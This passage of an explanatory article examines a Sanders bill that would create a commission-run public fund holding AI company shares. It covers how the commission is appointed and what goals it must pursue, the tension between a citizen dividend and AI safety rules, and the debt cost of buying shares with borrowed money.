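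The bill's provisions suggest the opposite danger for recipients. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, with at most four from one party, and could remove them only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but would not have to seek high returns. Its representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and a commission that did so would probably reduce the dividend.

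At $1,000 a person, the conflict between dividend income and AI safety rules is manageable, since few voters would give up a safety rule they cared about for a slightly larger payment. The conflict would be much more serious if the dividend were most people's income, because every restriction on AI would reduce what they had to live on. Giving people the shares directly would not remove this conflict, but if the law allowed it, they could reduce their exposure by selling some of their AI shares and buying shares in other industries.

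Economists on the left and right have also warned that a government in deficit would add to its debt by setting up a fund to buy shares, according to Prospect. If the federal government borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5% and bought shares that returned 6%, the profit would be $15 billion a year, or $44 a person, and taxpayers would owe the interest even in years when the shares fell. Sanders would avoid this debt by not paying for the shares, at the expense of existing shareholders.
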